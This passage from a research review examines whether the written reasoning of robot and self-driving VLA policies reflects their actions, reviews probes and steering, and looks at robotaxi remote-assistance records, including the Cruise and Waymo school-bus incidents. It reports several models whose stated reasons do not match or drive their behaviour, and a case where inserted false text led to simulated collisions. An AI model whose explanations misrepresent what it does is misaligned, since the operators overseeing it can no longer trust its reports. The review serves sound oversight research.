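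These outputs aren't always available while the robot is working. FastWAM learns partly by predicting images but doesn't predict them in use, so there is no picture to display. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, learning to predict images also didn't make FastWAM or LingBot-VA reach for the right object.

### Reasons in writing

Written reasoning looks the most promising for a briefing, because it is already in words. Before predicting each chunk of movements, the model generates text that becomes part of its input for that prediction. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a robot sorting clothes, whose text includes "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". According to the report, people can use such text to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps, though the evidence it offers for this is qualitative.

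Training on explanations can improve a robot's performance. The anonymous project page for *ARC* reports that π0.5's success rate on real-robot tasks rose from 9.5% to 91.7% after training on text that explained why each next action was appropriate. But the improvement doesn't show that the text explains the robot's behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action.

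A little notation shows how the two can come apart. If o is the camera picture, z the text and a the movements, the policy works as

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

The last term contains both z and o, so the picture can determine the movements directly, regardless of the text. In the strictest form of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues describe, the last term would be p(a | z), so the picture could affect the movements only through the text.

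Text can also predict behaviour without causing it. A driver can see from the brake lights of the car ahead that it is slowing down, although the lights don't slow it. An operator can use reliable text in the same way. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the text matches the robot's movements and whether changing the text changes the movements.

### Matching the text and changing it

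Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For the first test, they took scenes where the text stated a move to the left or right and checked which side the predicted path ended on.

For the second, they edited the text and measured how far the path moved. Even a harmless rewording can move it slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

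Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the average distance from the original path. They compared Δ with the change caused by blanking the cameras. The percentages below come from their reported distances and counts.

| Model and dataset | Stated side matched the path | Effect of changing the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 93% | 8% | 19% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 89% | 10% | 26% |
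| ORION, DriveLM | Too few cases | −1% | 7% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 49% | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 46% | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's text predicted the car's direction well, but reversing or otherwise changing the stated decision had a modest effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may have influenced the text and the path separately, making them agree. Changing Alpamayo 1.5's text had more effect, but the side it stated predicted the car's direction no better than chance. This measure of agreement may miss small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left around a truck could end up back in the middle of its lane. Δ measures how far the path moved, but not whether it moved in the direction the new text described.

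Deleting a robot policy's reasoning text can be a misleading test of whether the policy uses what the text means. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), a small policy succeeded in 100% of 40 episodes with its reasoning and 0% without it. This shows that the policy needs something in that position, but not that it uses the meaning. AutoVLA also reacted more to missing text than to a changed decision.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, used a driving simulator to test whether the meaning of ORION's text affects its driving or only the presence of text does. The text agreed with ORION's planned change of speed over 74–100% of the distance, depending on the situation. They then took a passage that made ORION brake and inserted it at other moments. It shortened the distance ORION was predicted to travel in 3 seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it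 by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore affected its driving, but not through the reasons a person would read in it.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, false text about a car ahead left the vehicle 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The researchers also put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a stationary car. Without the false text, it stopped for every obstacle. The simulator's images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, so the text may have less influence on real roads.

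Karnik and colleagues found that improving Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text could also improve its driving. A second model scored the text as Alpamayo generated it and steered it away from likely mistakes. This raised the share of correct reasoning, as judged by a language model, from 76% to 90%. In the 300 clips where the car normally strayed furthest from the recorded route, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, it fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which wasn't a significant change.

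Other driving models show no such link. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that models planned nearly identical paths for the same scene when researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, as long as the models still had the images or the car's recent motion. The paper concludes that these models generate the text alongside the path but don't use it to choose the path.

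### Two results from one robot policy

The evidence for robot arms looks contradictory, even for a single policy. Karnik and colleagues compared DeepThinkVLA's text with the gripper's next ten movements. When the text included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved in the correct direction 9.0% of the time and in the wrong direction 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1% of cases, it moved no more than 2 mm.

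That 9.0% probably understates the agreement. About 81% of the passages mentioned grasping or releasing, so many may have described something the robot would do later. But when the gripper did move, it moved in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time, which is harder to explain this way.

Editing the text barely changed the success rate. Over 100 episodes, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was significant. The edits did change some gripper commands, but not consistently in the direction the new text described.

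Trinh and colleagues got a very different result from DeepThinkVLA by swapping object names. They tested it on ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, with 600 episodes per combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Wrong objects | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot had the wrong instruction, correct reasoning text raised success by 48 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks, so the text affected what the robot did.

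The most likely explanation is that the text matters when the image doesn't make the task clear. In the scene with ten possible tasks, the policy could identify the right one only from language. In the other three groups of tasks, where the scene offered more clues, wrong names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size with 100 episodes. The two teams also edited different things, and it may be easier for text to redirect a policy to another object than to change when its gripper closes.

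This matters in the kitchen because a cluttered table allows many tasks, so the policy's text might help determine that it reaches for the cup. Once the gripper holds the cup, however, the picture may be enough to determine the next movement, and the sentence "the cup is heavy, so lift harder" could be irrelevant to why the arm keeps pulling.

### Agreement can break down when something goes wrong

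An operator mostly needs the text in unusual situations, so a high rate of agreement in ordinary ones is only partly reassuring. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) added a small sideways error to a driving model's written data about the car's motion. The model's reasoning remained correct, but its path became dangerously wrong.

Foutter and colleagues looked for similar mismatches by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text and predicted path were both appropriate responses, and for the same reason, in only 4.6% of cases. In one scene, according to the text, the car would yield to a cyclist, but the predicted path had it steer without slowing down.

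The researchers also trained a model with a reward for consistency. A language model checked five links in the chain from picture to description, justification, decision and path. On ordinary German roads, all five held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model trained only to improve its path. On the added hazards, the model rewarded for consistency scored 7.6%, about two scenes more than Alpamayo 1.5. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so they might respond better to real hazards.

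Another approach is to make the movements fit the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) checks the written plan while the robot is working and considers several possible sets of movements, then selects one that should carry out the plan. This could make the text a better forecast of what the robot will do, but a wrong plan would also lead to a wrong action more often.

There may also be less text to check in future. Generating it takes time, and a policy trained with the reasoning sometimes left out can work without it. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), switching off the text made it harder for the robot to handle some unfamiliar movements and objects but didn't seem to affect tasks about spatial relationships. Several 2026 models cited in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) do their intermediate reasoning in hidden values, so the operator has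 nothing to read.

### Reading and steering the network

If a policy has no readable output, a designer can try to read its internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations z while the robot works, label each moment with the fact they want to recover, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

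w · z + b

predicts the label. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses such probes to monitor π0.5 as it runs. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained 66 of them on the 33 layers of OpenVLA, an earlier robot policy. They covered facts such as whether one object was inside another, whether the robot had grasped something and which object it should move towards. A display could turn these into short labels.

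However, a probe can find information that the policy doesn't use to choose its movements. Jiang and colleagues could read the newly requested object from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 almost perfectly, even though both policies usually went for the original one. A display based on this probe would have shown the operator "BBQ sauce" while the arm reached for the tomato sauce. The probe's accuracy is less surprising given that the activations came from the part of the input that held the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar gap and attributes it to a later part of the network, which produces the movements.

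A better probe for an operator would predict what the robot is about to do, including its mistakes. Its developers would have to label the recordings with the object the robot actually reached for, and include many cases where that object differed from the one in the instruction.

A sparse autoencoder is less restricted than a probe, which can recover only the facts its developers thought to label. It is a network that rewrites each set of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, so that each nonzero number is more likely to represent one thing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses this method to look for signs of failure. Someone still has to work out what each number represents before an operator can read it.

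In steering, researchers increase or reduce an internal feature while the policy is running to see whether the robot moves differently. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered features for speed and direction in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, using OpenVLA in simulation and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts the strength of the steering as the robot moves. Steering experiments are better evidence than a probe alone that a feature influences the robot. But speed and direction are already visible in the action chunk, so an operator would learn more from a feature that represents the cup as heavy, if the network has one.

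### Predicting the robot and diagnosing it

Written reasoning seems to show what some learned policies intend, but this doesn't hold for learned policies in general. AutoVLA's text usually matched its direction, and the right text let DeepThinkVLA complete many tasks despite a wrong instruction. But ORION performed as well with scrambled reasons as with sensible ones, and some driving models' paths barely changed when their reasons did. A developer therefore has to test each policy, preferably in the kinds of situation that lead to takeovers.

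The test should depend on how the operator will use the text. For safety over the next few seconds, the text only needs to predict the movement, such as the arm pulling upwards, because the operator can stop the arm without knowing why it is moving. The action chunk may serve this purpose even better if it reaches far enough ahead.

Diagnosis is more demanding, because the operator wants to know what to change. If the text "the cup is heavy" is false but makes the arm pull harder, it still helps the operator, since correcting it should change what the robot does. If the text has no effect, the operator could correct it and the arm would pull just as hard. Text that is true but has no effect can be worse, because an operator who reads "a cable has caught the handle" may assume that the robot will stop pulling.

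Nguyen and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for developers. If the text controls the robot, it is a better explanation, but an error in it can cause a crash. Giving the text little control makes such errors less dangerous, but then the operator can't rely on the explanation.

A robot could at least save its images, text and action chunks from the seconds before it stopped. An engineer could then replace "the cup is heavy" with "the cup is light", run the policy again on the saved images, and compare the predicted movements without moving the arm. If the policy still predicted the same upward pull, and a paraphrase made no difference either, the stated weight of the cup was probably not the reason for the pull.

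## Records of remote assistance in service

Robotaxi companies employ people around the clock to help vehicles that have stopped and are waiting for guidance. In February and March 2026, seven US companies described this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating it. The letters are the companies' own accounts. They cover only road vehicles, which can usually stop safely, so they are an indirect guide to warehouse robots or humanoids.

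### What remote staff can do and see

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a distance. In remote assistance, the vehicle sends a question or a request for a suggestion but stays in control. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes only remote assistance. Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks, and a truck follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. Only Tesla's letter describes remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), starting from a standstill.

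The delays in the table come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the letters and follow-up questions.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposed choice or suggest another | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
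| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, drive it as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

These delays cover only the time a signal takes to travel. According to Waymo's letter, the average exchange takes "a matter of seconds", including the time a person needs to look and answer. If an answer took 5 seconds, a round trip of 0.3 seconds would account for 6% of it. The person would spend most of the rest working out what is going on, and no company published a precise figure for that time.

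Motional's letter gives the clearest description of a request. A vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops and sends the agent context and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blocked area. Zoox's staff use a tool that lets them see and hear what the vehicle does, and see what it plans to do next.

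Cruise, Motional and Zoox have shown parts of their displays in public. According to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, the displays show several camera views beside a simplified picture of the road and the objects the software has detected. An agent could compare the two to spot something the software missed. But the companies haven't published the full interfaces, and the letters don't explain how much of the vehicle's reasoning accompanies its plan.

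None of the seven letters describes showing agents a replay of the seconds before a request. The companies do record events. Waymo plays back real ones to train its agents, and May Mobility rebuilds poorly handled cases as training simulations. Some companies may offer live agents a replay without mentioning it in their letters. The use of recordings in training is not evidence that a replay helps an agent respond to a waiting vehicle.

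Waymo's agents don't follow any particar car, which is one important way they resemble the kitchen operator. Each request goes to an available agent, who answers it and then waits for the next one, probably from a different car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. An agent therefore usually hasn't seen what led up to a request, but a narrow question limits how much they need to find out.

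The same figures give an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time. Agents spend at most 106 seconds per ride on average, and probably much less because they also wait between requests. That time could be one long request per ride or several short ones. Waymo also says in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers, so the ones agents do answer are probably harder than average.

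The mix of requests also changes as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but now account for about 6%. A display designed around the most common request could soon be out of date.

### What practitioners asked for

For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI*, nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of remote operation, rated 57 kinds of information. Five experts rated them for remote driving and four for remote assistance. A score of 0 meant irrelevant, 1 nice to have and 2 necessary. The table gives average scores for when the operator joins and for when they are driving or assisting.

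| Information | Assistance: joining | Assistance: under way | Driving: joining | Driving: under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Who is in control | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Sound from outside | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Software's explanation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
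| Software's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The experts in the driving group wanted an explanation mainly when joining, which suits a briefing that appears at the handover and then disappears. The assistance group rated explanations low throughout, perhaps because the vehicle's question already identifies the uncertainty. But these groups are tiny. If one expert in the assistance group had rated an item 2 instead of 0, its average would have risen by 0.5. The experts also rated only information that stays on the screen, so a short message could still be useful despite a low score.

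The ratings overlap little with what researchers have tested. Experiments on transparency have concentrated on reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Both groups of experts rated a label showing who is in control as close to necessary, but hardly any experiments have tested such a label on its own. The experts could not rate a replay or a list of the vehicle's last actions, because the 57 items came from existing interfaces and included neither.

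People without this experience had different priorities. In the second part of the study, 36 people, nearly all men and with an average age of 26, guided a car past an obstacle by clicking on pictures of a street. They rated the label showing who is in control at 1.47 and the connection delay at 1.00, while the experts rated them at 2.00 and 1.50. The exercise had no real connection to lose, so participants had little reason to value either piece of information. Experiments that recruit students to rate displays may underestimate the importance of information that matters only when something goes wrong.

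Participants also finished faster with a display that showed less information while the car drove itself, averaging 65 seconds instead of 77. Practice could easily explain the gain, because everyone used that display second, in the same street. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the two displays.

Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked with robots. They challenge the assumption that an operator should know everything at all times. In their framework, what the operator needs to know changes during a task, and problems arise when the operator's awareness doesn't match those needs. Awareness can be lost, late, inaccurate, incomplete or excessive.

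Excess awareness is the least familiar of these problems because most experiments treat a higher awareness score as better. Waymo's agents suggest paths around obstacles and check whether cars are clean. An agent looking for rubbish on the back seat doesn't need the car's predicted path, but may need it for the next request. A fixed display would therefore show too much for checking cleanliness or too little for suggesting a path.

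### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. Fortune (2024) reports that the vehicle's systems contacted Cruise's control room in Arizona within seconds of the first impact, and that a live three-second video appeared on the remote agents' screens.

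The three-second clip is unlikely to have covered the whole event. If the car averaged 2 metres per second, for example, the dragging alone would have lasted three seconds. The Autopian quotes the later investigation report, in which one agent described the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and audible bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. These recollections don't establish which part the clip left out, because the agents may have learned some of this from the clip and some from a live view.

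The collision shows that the worst part of an event can come after the alarm. A clip that ends at the first impact can't show what the vehicle does next, which is another reason to keep the vehicle still and show live video beside any replay. Better video might not have helped the pedestrian, because the agents may not have had time to stop the car.

Viewers can still miss a crucial event in a longer video. According to Cruise, the investigation found that the company played, or tried to play, a 45-second video for regulators the next day. The video had nine panes and included the dragging, but Cruise's staff didn't point it out. Luu, who summarised the investigation report, notes that the California Department of Motor Vehicles claimed the video it saw left out the dragging. Even if the whole video played, someone watching nine panes at once could miss the crucial one unless somebody marked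 it.

The order of events was different when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A person may not always be involved before the car moves again, because Waymo states in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation. Waymo doesn't explain in the letter how a car would first check for someone underneath it.

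### A school bus and a one-word answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the order of events:

1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
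2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The correct answer was yes, and the car was already doing the right thing before it asked.

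The question combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that it isn't a school bus or that its signals are off, and a mistake about either fact produces the same answer. Separate questions about the lights and the stop arms would each direct the agent to something visible. An agent who couldn't see the lights or arms would also need a "can't tell" option.

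The evidence doesn't establish that the wording was to blame. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't cover what images the agent saw or what answers were available, and the investigators haven't determined the cause. The agent could have had a poor view or pressed the wrong button. Ordinary anchoring on the car's suggestion is an unlikely explanation, since it would have pushed the agent towards "Yes".

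The case also shows why it matters how much weight a vehicle gives to an answer. Let p be the car's own estimate of the chance that the signals are on, and a the chance that the agent answers correctly. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents are right 98% of the time. If the car starts with a 50% chance that the signals are on, a "No" lowers it to 2%. If its cameras suggest a 90% chance, the same "No" lowers it only to about 16%. A car that made this calculation would have good reason to keep waiting or ask a second agent.

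All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better when an agent suggests a path than when an agent supplies a fact the car can't establish itself, because the car can check a path for obstacles but has much less to check the fact against. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was approaching.

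The senator's office also suggested that an agent without a US driving licence or a slow connection might have contributed, but neither looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences are in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have changed the correct answer.

The Austin error is a single case, and correct answers don't lead to investigations, so it can't show how often agents make this kind of mistake. It also doesn't show that remote staff caused Waymo's wider problem with school buses, since the software alone may have been at fault in many of those cases. Waymo began a recall in December 2025 to change the software of 3,067 vehicles. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that the US road safety regulator is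 now examining whether the change was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

### Rules and missing figures

The senator's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, including any limit on delay, but some narrower rules apply. Zoox's letter states that the company trains its staff to meet a section of California's vehicle regulations, and that its federal exemption permits remote guidance subject to training and reporting requirements. German law sets qualifications for remote operators, and one experiment recruited people with a university or state-certified technical degree to match those qualifications. But even a well-qualified agent can give a wrong answer if the display doesn't show a school bus's stop arms.

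All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Several evidently have even more useful figures that they did not publish. Waymo measures whether agents' answers are correct and how long each request takes to handle. Motional records how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request, and Tesla audits a sample of cases to check whether the operator took the right action. Motional was the only company to state directly that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss.

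Even the handling times wouldn't reveal time to understanding, since the Austin agent's wrong "No" also completed a request.

Companies would also need to report wrong "No" and wrong "Yes" answers separately, as with hit rates and correct rejection rates. If the bus's signals are on in only 5 of every 100 school bus queries, an agent who always answers "No" would be right 95% of the time but would miss every case in which children were getting on or off.
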